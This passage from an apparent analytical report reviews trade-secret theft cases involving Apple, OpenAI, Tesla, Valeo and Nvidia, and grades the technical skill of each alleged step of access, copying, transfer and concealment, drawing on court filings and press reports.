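The messages about the file copying also show how people can keep access after they leave a job. The colleague, presumably Liu's manager, had to record the departure in Workday, a personnel system, by pressing what he called "the sad button". He put this off so that he could finish the copying first. On 23 January, the day after Liu's last day, he saw a notice that someone called Chang had joined a spreadsheet, became nervous and decided to press the button at once. Liu thought it might be a different Chang. The reason for the one-day delay was innocent, and nothing connects it to the bug.

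This is good evidence for part of OpenAI's case. If Apple's staff consulted an engineer at another company about unreleased products, Apple can't assume that he stole all the Apple information he had. Liu may have opened the storage on 5 March to answer the question, since he named the folder and described a diagram to look for. Separating visits like that from the rest would require the server logs.

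The messages don't explain everything in Apple's account. OpenAI says Apple's employees asked Liu to help them locate information, but nobody asks him to log in or download anything in the published messages. He could have answered most of the questions from memory. He had found the storage open four days before the request on 13 February. Helping his former team also wouldn't explain sending Peng links for an interview at OpenAI. Someone at Apple who was added to the conversation on 5 March called it "highly irregular" and asked to be removed.

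OpenAI also says, without giving figures, that residual access is common at Apple because the company doesn't manage access properly when people leave. It says former employees can still reach files they don't want or know about. Apple's "few other users" counted only people affected by one bug, while OpenAI seems to mean any leftover access, so the two claims don't necessarily conflict. Liu's personal iCloud account, which held work files when he left, is an example of the broader kind.

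If OpenAI is right, that could weaken Apple's claim that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. It would not make the downloads proper, since an engineer does not have permission to use an old login just because it still works.

Third, OpenAI flatly denied having or wanting any of Apple's trade secrets. It can reasonably speak for its own intentions, but it is less able to know what each of more than 400 former Apple employees has kept. Apple can't see inside OpenAI, so both companies' general statements are weak evidence without an examination of the devices.

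The two companies also argued over the letter of 23 February, which Apple alleged OpenAI never answered. The published emails show that Apple's lawyer then mistakenly sent OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, a second email meant for Wang. It thanked Wang for a phone call that, by the lawyer's account, he had just made. Chang, who had never spoken to the lawyer, complained to Apple's in-house lawyers that evening. OpenAI could fairly call the mistake careless, but its own account is not quite accurate either. It says the lawyers emailed the wrong person, whereas the lawyer said that only the second email was misdirected. Chang's published reply did not address the warning in the first email.

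### A schematic, a simulation and an AI agent

About six weeks after Apple sued, OpenAI handed over the laptop that Liu had kept. On 31 August, Apple alleged in court, based on what it had found on the laptop, that Liu had downloaded a "highly confidential" circuit schematic and loaded it into LTspice, a program that predicts how a circuit will perform before anyone builds it (Wright, 2026, *Apple Claims Former Employee Stole Trade Secrets for OpenAI*).

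This was in March, two months after he left. He then allegedly told people he had run the simulation for work on power conversion, according to a MacRumors report quoted in *Apple's New Evidence in OpenAI Lawsuit* (Tsai, 2026).

The accounts differ on which computer Liu used. Wright says Liu downloaded the schematic on the Apple laptop. The report that Tsai quotes says he worked with it on a Mac mini that later synchronised with the laptop, which is how Apple knew about it. Both could be true if he downloaded the file on one machine and used it on the other. If the second account is right, keeping the laptop was a serious mistake, because it gave Apple a record of work he had done on another computer.

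Apple also alleges that Liu used an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. According to the headline of MacRumors' *Apple Says Former Engineer Used Stolen Trade Secrets at OpenAI* (2026), he taught the agent to run the secrets, while Wright writes that he deployed it to run simulations of the schematic. Neither description means that anyone trained an OpenAI model on Apple's designs. Giving an agent a file and instructions doesn't normally change the underlying model, although the agent's saved instructions and results could preserve confidential details after the original file is gone.

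The defendants' forensic expert reported no evidence that Liu had used a supposed trade-secret file with any AI platform, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). This contradicts the claim about the agent but doesn't address the claim about the simulation, because LTspice is not an AI platform.

Apple's expert also concluded that in June Liu told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then use them more. Restoring a device normally erases it, so Apple presented this as a risk to evidence. The defendants replied that Apple does not argue that either of them deleted or restored anything. Judge Edward Davila declined to choose between the experts at that stage.

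The simulation matters more to the case than the agent. Tsai remarked that there seems to be a lot of evidence against Liu, but that Apple is suing OpenAI. xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI failed for a similar reason. Apple's position is better in one respect, because Liu was working for OpenAI in March. If he ran the simulation for that job, Apple has an example of an OpenAI employee using Apple's material at work. Apple would still have to prove that the schematic was a trade secret and that OpenAI is responsible for what Liu did.

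### Parts carried to job interviews

Apple's allegations against Tan, who worked there for 24 years, are mostly about recruitment, but some concern how material left the company. Apple says he emailed himself information about its suppliers before he left. At OpenAI, he allegedly told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring parts to their interviews for "show and tell". OpenAI allegedly asked for items including batteries, circuit boards and housings in different colours. One surprised candidate said he hadn't known that people could take such things from the office.

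Carrying a battery to an interview is level 0, and software that monitors file transfers cannot record it. Hardware was also carried out of Apple by hand in an earlier criminal case about its car project. But "parts" could mean components from products already on sale, which anyone could buy and take apart. Apple says the sessions would disclose its proprietary technology, but its complaint does not identify a secret part that someone actually brought.

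Apple also alleges that Tan kept or obtained an internal document for managers describing its security checks on departing employees, and that OpenAI showed it to recruits before they resigned. OpenAI also allegedly advised them not to name their next employer. If they did, Apple would remove them at once, whereas people who leave normally can keep working, with their access, through two weeks' notice. This would be level 1 (alleged), and it is an easy way to extend access because Apple's decision depends partly on what the employee tells it.

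OpenAI says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. It also accuses Apple of treating ordinary job interviews as theft.

### The injunction, the countersuit and 481 claimed secrets

On 3 August Apple asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI and the two men from acquiring, using or disclosing its secrets, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against the use of Apple's information. But he called Apple's request to inspect every device and repository that held its secrets a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Apple's lawyer replied that the company wanted to inspect only a few people's devices.

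OpenAI voluntarily agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*). It also agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*). The promise not to use the secrets is not an admission, because a company that says it has none of the secrets loses little by making it.

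In late November Apple's spokesperson said that OpenAI had "already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information". Inquisitr, which quoted the statement, did not give the order's date or terms and described the injunction only as something Apple had requested. The order may only have made the October promise binding.

Apple has had more success getting evidence. On 13 October Davila ordered the defendants to hand over forensic images they had already made, documents used to interview Apple's staff, and Liu's LINE conversations with Peng since 1 January. He also let Apple question Liu, Tan and Peng under oath. But he refused to give Apple early access to all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, and called Apple's term "Apple Originated Information" amorphous. Two weeks later he ordered OpenAI to give more details about its recruitment and its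 employees' devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

Apple claims 481 trade secrets, but that figure is not a count of what Liu downloaded. Waymo initially claimed 121 and had cut its list to eight by the time of its trial.

OpenAI countersued on 27 November. Its main accusation mirrors Apple's. It says an engineer left Apple, spent six months at OpenAI and then returned to Apple, after sending more than a hundred confidential files about unreleased hardware to personal accounts. That method would be level 0. OpenAI also says he presented its product plans to senior Apple executives, a claim it needs to connect the copying to Apple itself. Apple says it investigated and found none of OpenAI's information.

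In its countersuit, OpenAI says Apple encourages staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, makes it hard to separate work from personal material when they leave, and continues to access those accounts afterwards. OpenAI argues that this lets Apple accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*. Apple's spokesperson answered that the case is about deliberate theft, not "inadvertent retention".

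Apple's argument is stronger in Liu's case, because an untidy exit process might explain why he had old files in iCloud, but not why he went back for new ones. OpenAI's argument is stronger for the others Apple has accused. Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees "retained or used" its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. "Retained" could include people who simply still have old work files in a personal account.

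## Drives, wireless transfers and carried-out hardware: other self-driving car cases

Between 2018 and 2023, long before Apple sued OpenAI, federal authorities charged three departing Apple engineers, Xiaolang Zhang, Jizhong Chen and Weibao Wang, with stealing trade secrets from the company's self-driving car project. Zhang pleaded guilty, Chen denies the charge, and Wang flew to China on the day that agents searched his home. In two civil cases from the same years over parking and driving software, the car-parts supplier Valeo sued Nvidia, and Tesla sued one of its former engineers.

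### How Apple controlled access to the car project

Apple never publicly acknowledged that it was building a car, and in February 2024 it told staff it was ending the project, according to the Taiwanese news report *AirDrop偷走機密 蘋果造車洩密案* (林, 2026). Most public information about the project's security comes from criminal cases. FBI agent Eric Proudfoot gives the fullest description in the *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against Zhang.

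An employee needed a status called "disclosure" to learn anything about the project. Someone who already had that status had to request it for them and give a business reason, and an administrator approved or refused. By 2018, about 5,000 of Apple's more than 135,000 full-time employees had it. To open the project's databases, they also had to log in to Apple's private network and get a second permission, unless Apple classed them as "core" employees. About 2,700 people could open at least one database. About 1,200 could enter the building where the team worked, according to Business Insider, which quoted the complaint against Chen.

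These measures controlled who could get in, and Apple had let Zhang and Wang in because they worked on the project full time. Chen also worked on it. Gaining access was level 0 on the skill scale in all three cases.

Apple relied more on rules to control what people did with the material afterwards. Employees signed an agreement not to transfer Apple's intellectual property without its consent. They also attended in-person secrecy training, where Apple told them that family members should not have information about the project. The training also barred them from storing Apple's material on devices outside their "personal control". Read literally, that rule would not forbid an engineer from using a hard drive at home, although the signed agreement would.

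### Xiaolang Zhang: a resignation meeting and a wife's laptop

Zhang joined Apple in December 2015, where he designed and tested circuit boards that analysed data from the car's sensors. He took paternity leave from 1 to 28 April 2018 and travelled to China with his family. On Monday 30 April he told his supervisor he was resigning to live nearer his mother, who was ill. Later in the meeting he said he was going to work for XMotors, the Chinese electric-car company better known as Xpeng.

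The supervisor thought Zhang was being evasive and asked someone from Apple's security staff to join them. Apple took back two iPhones and a MacBook, cut off his access and had him escorted off the site. The next day, its investigators started reviewing his network records, badge history and devices. Proudfoot did not mention any automatic alert, so Apple apparently investigated only because of how Zhang had behaved in the meeting.

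Zhang's recorded database activity rose sharply over the weekend of 28 and 29 April. In one database, he generated 581 rows of activity on the 28th, compared with 610 in the whole of the previous month. In another, which held technical documents, he generated 3,390 rows over the two days, more than twice his total from July 2017 to March 2018. Each row presumably records one action, such as a search, so these figures are not a count of the files he took.

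Badge records and camera footage also showed him at Apple at about 9.14 p.m. on the Saturday, while he was still on leave. He went into the project's software and hardware labs and left less than an hour later with a keyboard, some cables and a large box.

Apple interviewed him again on 2 May. Zhang first denied that he had come in during his leave or taken any of Apple's property. When the investigators told him they knew about the Saturday visit, he withdrew the denial. According to Proudfoot, he then admitted taking data from the databases and sending it to his wife's laptop by AirDrop. He also admitted removing two circuit boards and a Linux server from the hardware lab. He left, came back within an hour with the laptop and the equipment, and agreed to let Apple search the laptop.

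Zhang said that he had taken the equipment before his leave, which began four weeks earlier. If so, the server was not in the large box, and it was missing from a secret lab for at least a month without Apple connecting the loss to him. Proudfoot did not explain what was in the box.

The laptop had a folder called "RECENT" that held about 40 gigabytes, and its logs recorded AirDrop activity on 29 and 30 April. Apple told the FBI that about 60 per cent of the data on the laptop was "highly problematic". Press reports, including *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Hearing, 2022), put the amount at 24 gigabytes. That figure seems to be 60 per cent of 40 gigabytes, but the 40 gigabytes were in one folder and the percentage applied to the whole laptop, so the real amount could be different.

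Files sent by AirDrop do not have to pass through an employer's network, where monitoring software could record them. Apple's database logs showed what Zhang had downloaded. Proudfoot's evidence of where the files went next came from Zhang's admission and from a laptop Zhang had handed over voluntarily. Apple was also examining Zhang's work MacBook, which might have shown where the files went, but Proudfoot did not report the result.

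Zhang first told Apple that he wanted to study the data because he was interested in "platforms", and that the hardware might help him in a different job at Apple, where he had been discussing a transfer. But when FBI agents searched his home on 27 June, he told them that he had moved the files because he had to return his work laptop and wanted access to them later, which fits the timing much better.

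FBI agents arrested Zhang on 7 July at San Jose airport, after he had bought a last-minute ticket to Hangzhou and gone through security. He may have been trying to flee, as many accounts say, since he was travelling alone ten days after the search, but he had bought a return ticket.

A grand jury indicted him on 12 July over a single document, 25 pages of schematics for one of the project's circuit boards, and he pleaded not guilty, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018). Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024) reported that he changed his plea to guilty in August 2022. The indictment did not charge him over the server, the boards or the rest of the data, so the conviction covers less than accounts of the case usually describe.

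Prosecutors asked for Zhang to serve a year in prison, according to MacDailyNews' *Former Apple engineer who stole Project Titan trade secrets sentenced* (2024). On 5 February 2024, Judge Edward Davila sentenced him to 120 days, followed by three years of supervised release. Zhang also had to pay an agreed $146,984 in restitution, but no fine. The U.S. District Court, Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2024) record that Davila lowered the sentence at the government's request under section 5K1.1 of the sentencing guidelines. That section allows shorter sentences for defendants who substantially help investigate or prosecute someone else.

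Davila also ordered Zhang to forfeit property that agents had seized, including a packet of confidential Apple material and confidential documents about the car project, neither of which Proudfoot had described. The property also included several sets of confidential documents from Marvell, a chip company. The indictment did not concern Marvell, and the minutes do not record how Zhang got its documents.

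### Grading Zhang's theft step by step

Zhang's case is a good one to grade in full because Proudfoot, in his sworn account, described nearly every step and reported that Zhang admitted most of them. Those admissions go further than Zhang's guilty plea.

| Step | What Zhang did | Evidence | Skill level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Used his own account and badge | Apple's records | 0 |
| Collection | Ran bulk searches and downloaded technical documents over a weekend | Apple's logs; admitted to Apple | 0 |
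| Transfer out: files | Sent them by AirDrop to his wife's laptop | The laptop's logs; admitted to Apple and the FBI | 0 |
| Transfer out: equipment | Removed two circuit boards and a server from the lab | Admitted to Apple; he returned them | 0 |
| Concealment | Denied the Saturday visit and taking Apple's property | Apple's interview, as reported by the FBI | 1 |
| Use | Nothing known | None made public | Unknown |

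The AirDrop transfer is the hardest step to grade. It would be level 1 if Zhang had chosen AirDrop to avoid software that monitors uploads. Proudfoot did not allege that he did, and AirDrop is the easiest way to move a folder between two Apple laptops in the same house.

The concealment barely merits Level 1, because lying to an investigator takes no technique and the lie was exposed during the interview. Proudfoot described no renamed files, deleted logs or wiped disks. Zhang said that colleagues were there during the Saturday night visit and showed him a proprietary chip, so he was not hiding from everyone, even though the visit looks furtive on camera.

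Zhang was claiming to work for XMotors by the time of the complaint. 林 reported that Xpeng said it had received no confidential Apple information from him, but Xpeng would have had good reason to say so whether or not it was true.

A simple rule could have caught the downloads, because it is unusual for an engineer on paternity leave to suddenly download technical documents in bulk, whatever the documents are. Apple already had the records but didn't review them until after the weekend, when a supervisor's suspicions prompted it to.

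### Jizhong Chen: a colleague noticed the camera

Chen, an electrical engineer, joined the car project in June 2018, a few weeks before the FBI arrested Zhang. On 11 January 2019, a colleague saw him taking photographs with a wide-angle lens in the project's secure workspace, according to Caixin Global (2019). The colleague reported him. CNN (2019), citing the complaint, also wrote that this first made Apple suspicious.

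With Chen's consent, Apple's investigators looked at his personal devices and found more than 100 photographs of his computer screen and a backup of his entire work computer. One photograph showed a diagram of the car's sensors and how they connected to the parts that would physically drive it, and another showed a custom set of wires. Prosecutors said Chen admitted taking the photographs and backing up about 2,000 files, including manuals and schematics, to his own hard drive. The FBI agent who wrote the complaint had heard at least the admission about the photographs second-hand, from Apple's security staff.

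Both methods are level 0. The hard drive accounted for far more material than the camera, but the camera attracted a colleague's attention. Coworkers in a shared office may see someone photographing a screen, as prosecutors say Samaneh Ghandali and Mohammadjavad Khosravi also did. The colleague would have had much less to notice if Chen had only plugged in the drive.

Apple's screens also displayed the logged-in user's name, and Chen's name appeared in his own photographs. Such a label can show whose screen was photographed if the company later obtains the picture, and it might deter some people, but it cannot block or detect a photograph.

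Chen had applied for a job with a Chinese self-driving car company without telling Apple. FBI agents arrested him in January 2019, the day before he was due to fly to China, according to *Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets* (2019). He said he kept the files as "insurance" because he feared losing his job. If a jury believed him, it would still have to decide whether he meant to profit from the secrets himself.

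It is not known when Chen made the backup. He started working there about seven months before it was detected, so detection cannot have taken much longer than that, and it may have taken only days.

Chen had pleaded not guilty by May 2023, according to MacRumors' *Another Former Apple Employee Charged With Stealing Car Secrets for China* (2023), and 林 said he still denied guilt in November 2026. The case against him therefore rests on allegations and reported admissions nearly eight years after his arrest.

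### Weibao Wang: found in the logs after he had left

Wang left Apple two weeks before Zhang resigned, and nobody suspected anything at the time. He had joined in March 2016 as a software engineer on a team that worked on speeding up annotation, the labelling of real objects so that software can learn to recognise them. According to the US Attorney's Office indictment of April 2023, he accepted a job on 22 November 2017 with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company that was developing self-driving cars. He stayed at Apple for almost five more months.

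In its announcement of the charges, *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets*, the US Attorney's Office said the new job came a little more than two and a half years after Wang got access to Apple's sensitive material. That must be a mistake, because the dates in the indictment are about 20 months apart.

Wang resigned by email on 3 April 2018, and his last day was 16 April. An exit interview depends heavily on what the employee is willing to say. Wang did not tell his supervisor at the interview where he was going, and he left normally. Zhang, who mentioned XMotors in a similar meeting, was escorted out the same day.

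In May 2018 Apple's staff reviewed access logs for the project's databases and found that Wang had opened large amounts of sensitive information in the days before he left. The indictment gives no reason for the review, but Zhang's case very probably prompted it, at least in part. Apple had begun examining Zhang's use of the same project's databases on 1 May, and the FBI searched both men's homes on 27 June. If Zhang's case did prompt the review, a supervisor's doubts about Zhang also led Apple to Wang, who had already left.

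Agents found Apple's confidential material on Wang's personal desktop computer and an external hard drive. The material included the project's entire source code as it stood around the time he left. Most of the files listed in the charges had last been opened after he left Apple, while he was working for the subsidiary. This is more than investigators reported about Zhang or Chen, though opening a file does not show that he used it in his new job.

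Prosecutors have not publicly explained how the files got from Apple's network to Wang's home. He could have copied them straight to the drive, sent them over the internet or used some other method, so the transfer is graded "unknown". His access is graded level 0.

The dates in the charges raise a further puzzle:

| Count | Date in the indictment | Material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 2016 | All the source code for the autonomous system |
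| 2 | 18 April 2018 | Tracking |
| 3 | 15 April 2018 | Behaviour planner |
| 4 | 14 April 2018 | Architecture design |
| 5 | April 2018 | Descriptions of hardware systems |
| 6 | 15 April 2018 | Motion planner |

The first date is five months after Wang joined and more than a year before he accepted the other job. Code from the spring of 2018 cannot have left Apple in the summer of 2016, so either he took the source code more than once or the date refers to something other than the copy that agents found. The second count is dated two days after his last day at work, which could mean that he still had access or only that he moved the file between his own devices then.

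Apple's detection delay was about 21 months if measured from August 2016, or between two and seven weeks if measured from mid-April 2018. The shorter period fits what Apple saw in its logs, but prosecutors used the earlier date in the charges.

Wang was at home during the search and told the agents he had no plans to travel. At 8.34 that evening he bought a one-way ticket from San Francisco to Guangzhou, and boarded a flight that left shortly before midnight. A grand jury indicted him almost five years later on six counts of theft and attempted theft. The US attorney said in May 2023 that Wang was still in China, according to AppleInsider, and 林 reported the same in November 2026. No court has tested the allegations.

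### Valeo and Nvidia: code on a shared screen

Valeo did not discover its loss from its own logs. It says that a former employee accidentally showed the code to his old colleagues.

Mohammad Moniruzzaman worked on parking and driving assistance at Valeo before moving to Nvidia in 2021. Both companies were suppliers on a Mercedes-Benz project, so he still dealt with former colleagues. When he minimised a presentation he was showing them on a video call in 2022, a source code file was open behind it. Valeo alleged that the file path on the screen still included the name "ValeoDocs". Its staff recognised the code and took a screenshot before anyone alerted him, according to Silicon Republic's *Nvidia sued for ‘stealing’ trade secrets from German arm of Valeo*, which quoted the complaint.

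Valeo then carried out an IT audit, which it said confirmed that Moniruzzaman had downloaded all its source code for parking and driving assistance before he left. Valeo must therefore have had some record of the download, and the call gave it a reason to look. The copying took place in 2021, so it probably went undiscovered for at least several months.

According to BNN Bloomberg, Valeo alleged that he transferred tens of thousands of files and six gigabytes of source code to his personal email account and tried to hide it. Email services usually limit attachments to a few tens of megabytes, so he may have used file storage linked to the account instead of sending messages. Either method would be level 0.

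A German court convicted Moniruzzaman of stealing Valeo's trade secrets, according to Midpage's *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025), a summary of a ruling in Valeo's American lawsuit against Nvidia. Yang and Wang of the trade publication Digitimes also reported the conviction. It did not settle whether Nvidia benefited from the theft, which was the subject of the lawsuit Valeo filed in California on 7 November 2023.

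Nvidia argued that he had acted alone. It had put him on leave, dismissed him and tried to reverse all the changes he had made to its code. Valeo replied that the clean-up was incomplete and that Nvidia's staff could still access contaminated code. Valeo also pointed to a second engineer, Mohamed Shawki Elamir, who had kept some of its files when he moved to Nvidia. Elamir denied using them there.

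On 28 August 2025 the court refused to end the case before trial, finding enough "circumstantial" evidence for a jury to consider whether Nvidia had benefited, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Trial Over Engineer’s ‘Stolen’ Code Oops Moment* (2025) reported. Claims over four of the disputed secrets could go ahead, though one only in part. Nvidia won on three others because Valeo had no evidence that Nvidia had acquired or used them.

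Valeo's case against Nvidia got further than xAI's against OpenAI, mainly because Moniruzzaman, unlike Li, had worked for the new employer and contributed code to the same kind of product. Valeo also had evidence about Nvidia's code. Nvidia tried to remove Moniruzzaman's work, but deleting an engineer's changes does not necessarily remove what other engineers have learned from them or built on them, and it can be hard to show afterwards that nothing is left.

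The court moved the trial from November 2025 to January 2026 so that the companies could try mediation, according to Daily Journal's *Valeo, Nvidia delay trial to pursue settlement talks*. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025) reported that the companies settled in December without disclosing the terms and that the court cancelled the trial. A jury therefore never decided whether Valeo's code had ended up in Nvidia's product.

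### Guangzhi Cao and Tesla's Autopilot code

Guangzhi Cao worked on computer vision for Tesla's neural network team from 2017 until January 2019, when he left for XMotors, Xpeng's American arm, which Zhang had also planned to join. Tesla sued Cao that March but did not sue Xpeng.

Tesla alleged that Cao uploaded more than 300,000 files and directories, including the source code for its Autopilot driver-assistance system, to his personal iCloud account. The upload was level 0. As with Levandowski's 14,000 files, the number may reflect the size of the project more than what Cao wanted.

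Benzinga (2021) reported that Tesla also accused him of trying to hide the copying by deleting 120,000 files from his work computer, clearing his browser history and disconnecting the computer from his iCloud account. These steps would be level 1 if he took them to hide the copying, but people leaving a job also clear personal data from their work computers and sign out of their own accounts. The 120,000 deleted files are harder to explain that way, unless they were copies he no longer needed.

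Cao admitted early on that he had uploaded the code. He said he had done it while working at Tesla and had intended to delete it, according to Yicai Global's *Tesla, Ex-Staffer Reach Settlement Over Alleged Autopilot Source Code Theft*. The dispute was mostly about what happened afterwards. Tesla alleged that he had opened the source code on several devices after joining Xpeng. His lawyer said he had never opened any Tesla data after leaving or given any to XMotors or anyone else, Teslarati reported.

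A neutral third party compared Tesla's source code with Xpeng's and found no Tesla technology in Xpeng's driver-assistance system, according to InsideEVs' *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP*. That is better evidence than either company's claims. Code comparisons are good at finding copied code, even after someone has changed the names in it, but much worse at detecting that an engineer read a rival's code, learned which approaches had failed and wrote something different.

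Tesla and Cao settled in April 2021. Cao apologised for keeping the code after he left and paid Tesla what Ren, writing in the South China Morning Post, called a token sum. He did not admit using the code or passing it on, and the settlement did not resolve Tesla's claim that he had opened it at Xpeng.

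## How much technical skill the thefts required

Many of the accused are very capable engineers, but almost all the methods that courts, prosecutors and employers say they used to get material out were simple. None of the steps described in public documents rates above level 1 on the four-level scale, and most rate 0.

In June 2025 Tesla sued Zhongjie Li, who had worked on hand sensors for its humanoid robot, Optimus. It alleged that he downloaded files about the robot onto two personal smartphones in the weeks before he left (Fortune, 2025). In December 2025 X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued Yao Yue, a former lead engineer, alleging that she copied six million lines of source code onto USB drives to start her own company (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft*, 2025).

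The third lawsuit concerns an engineer named Yatskov, whom Tesla told to hand in the devices to which he had copied confidential information. He allegedly handed in a dummy laptop, prepared to look as if it had held only harmless documents such as an offer letter, according to TechSpot's *Tesla sues ex-employee for allegedly stealing supercomputer trade secrets*. Using a decoy takes some nerve and planning, but only techniques that an office worker could manage, so it is level 1.

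### Fifteen cases, step by step

The table lists the best-established cases first. "Alleged 1" means that only prosecutors or a former employer say the person did the act, or did it to avoid discovery.

| Case | Access | Collection | Transfer out | Concealment | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | 0: his job | 1: pasted documents into Apple Notes | 0: uploaded PDFs to a personal account | 1: had a colleague scan his badge; signed a false affidavit | Theft convictions, under appeal; concealment from the indictment |
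| Anthony Levandowski, Google | 0: his job | 0: downloaded a whole repository | 0: copied files to his own laptop | 1: wiped his work laptop | Copying admitted; wiping a preliminary finding; guilty plea on one other document |
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | 0: his job | 0: bulk downloads | 0: AirDrop; carried equipment out | 1: lied to investigators | Guilty plea on one document; other steps admitted, according to the FBI |
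| Mohammad Moniruzzaman, Valeo | 0: his job | 0: downloaded source code | 0: personal account | Unknown | German conviction; details alleged by Valeo |
| Guangzhi Cao, Tesla | 0: his job | Unknown | 0: personal iCloud | Alleged 1: deleted files and browser history | Upload admitted; the rest alleged |
| Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali and Mohammadjavad Khosravi, Google and others | 0: their jobs | Alleged 1: photographed screens | 0: chat channels | Alleged 1: false affidavits | Indictment |
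| Xuechen Li, xAI | 0: his job | 0: compressed files | 0: personal account | Alleged 1: renamed files, deleted logs | Alleged; xAI reports an admission |
| Jizhong Chen, Apple | 0: his job | 0: photographed screens, backed up his computer | 0: own hard drive | Unknown | Alleged; prosecutors report an admission |
| Weibao Wang, Apple | 0: his job | 0: opened many files | Unknown | Alleged 1: did not name his new employer | Indictment |
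| Chang Liu, Apple | 0: storage still opened after he left | 0: downloaded chosen files | 0: saved them on a laptop he had kept | Alleged 1: moved chats to another app | Alleged and denied |
| Jimmy Fraiture, xAI | 0: his job | Unknown | 0: AirDrop | Unknown | Alleged |
| Yatskov, Tesla | 0: his job | Unknown | 0: own devices | Alleged 1: dummy laptop | Copying admitted, according to the court filing; the rest alleged |
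| Zhongjie Li, Tesla | 0: his job | Unknown | 0: two smartphones | Unknown | Alleged |
| Yao Yue, X | 0: her job | Unknown | 0: USB drives | Unknown | Alleged |
| Engineer who returned to Apple, OpenAI | 0: his job | Unknown | 0: personal accounts | Unknown | Alleged |

Of the 60 steps, 36 are level 0, 11 are level 1 (seven of them only alleged) and 13 are unknown.

### Nobody had to break in

Every access grade is 0. Liu's case comes closest to a break-in, but even Apple says he tried the storage and was surprised that it opened, which it blames on an unknown bug. xAI sued Xuechen Li under California's computer-crime statute, among other claims, but that statute covers copying data without permission as well as hacking, so a company can use it against someone who was allowed to open the files.

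Nearly all the accused were insiders, so the zeros for access are not surprising. The zeros for transfer are more surprising, because companies buy monitoring software largely to stop this step. In fourteen of the fifteen cases, an ordinary tool such as a cloud account, AirDrop, a USB drive or a phone was enough. The method in the fifteenth case, Wang's, is unknown.

Nine of the fifteen took some step to hide what they had done or allegedly done, and none went beyond simple evasion. The other six are harder to judge. Valeo, for example, said that Moniruzzaman tried to hide his transfer, but the public accounts do not explain how.

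The evidence for the zeros is also better than the evidence for the ones. Cao and Levandowski both admitted copying files, but neither is publicly reported to have admitted the steps that may have hidden the copying. People probably admit to copying more readily than to hiding it because copying can have an innocent explanation. Xuechen Li may be an exception. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI said that he also admitted trying to cover his tracks.

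Some cases score a 1 because of motive alone. Chen and the Ghandali-Khosravi couple all allegedly photographed screens, but only the couple get a 1, because prosecutors say they did it to avoid detection.

I doubt that any of this reflects a lack of ability.

 Engineers who design processors or train language models could presumably have used harder methods, but easy ones were enough to get the files out.

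### No filing alleges stolen model weights

No company or prosecutor in these cases has publicly accused anyone of taking a model's weights, not even xAI, which lists weights among its secrets.

One reason is that most of the cases are about cars, chips, phones or robots. Only three of the accused allegedly took files from a company whose main product was a language model: Xuechen Li, Fraiture and the OpenAI engineer who returned to Apple. The engineer's files were about hardware. Another reason is file size. The six million lines of source code that Yue allegedly took would normally come to a few hundred megabytes, which fits on any USB drive, while the weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. A company can also keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas knowledge of how to train a model is spread across code, documents, chats and people's memories (Brass-Gershovich,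 Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND, 2026).

The accused may not have wanted model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. An engineer who moved to a rival AI company would have all three. The rival would also find it hard to run someone else's model without its staff noticing.

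The low skill grades are therefore poor evidence of how hard it would be to steal model weights. An engineer whose own account couldn't open the weights would have to bypass an access control, which nobody in the table had to do.

### What officials mean by "deliberate"

Officials described "deliberate steps to evade detection" in the Ghandali and Khosravi case. These were mostly sending files to chat channels, photographing screens and signing false statements, which take little technical skill. The phrase may still be accurate, because "deliberate" refers to intent, not difficulty. Prosecutors have to prove what a defendant knew, and even a simple attempt to hide something is good evidence of that.

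The same goes for "calculated breach of trust", which is what the Justice Department called Ding's conduct. The acts don't suggest that the theft was sophisticated, though a reader could easily take both phrases to mean that it was.

Employers have a reason to make a thief sound skilled, since their security measures look more reasonable if only an expert could have got past them. Apple's statement that Liu "exploited" a bug is the clearest example.

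Simple methods can be well chosen, and this scale does not measure planning or knowledge of a particular employer, both of which probably mattered more than technique. Ding needed no training to copy material through Apple Notes, but doing so seems to have avoided alerting Google's monitoring software for almost a year, and he must have known or guessed something about what the software looked for.

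### What level 2 looks like: Nickolas Sharp

Nickolas Sharp, a more skilled insider, was a senior developer at the network-equipment company Ubiquiti, which the Justice Department calls only "Company-1". He had credentials for its cloud servers and code repositories. In December 2020, while interviewing for another job, he used his administrative access to download gigabytes of confidential data, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*).

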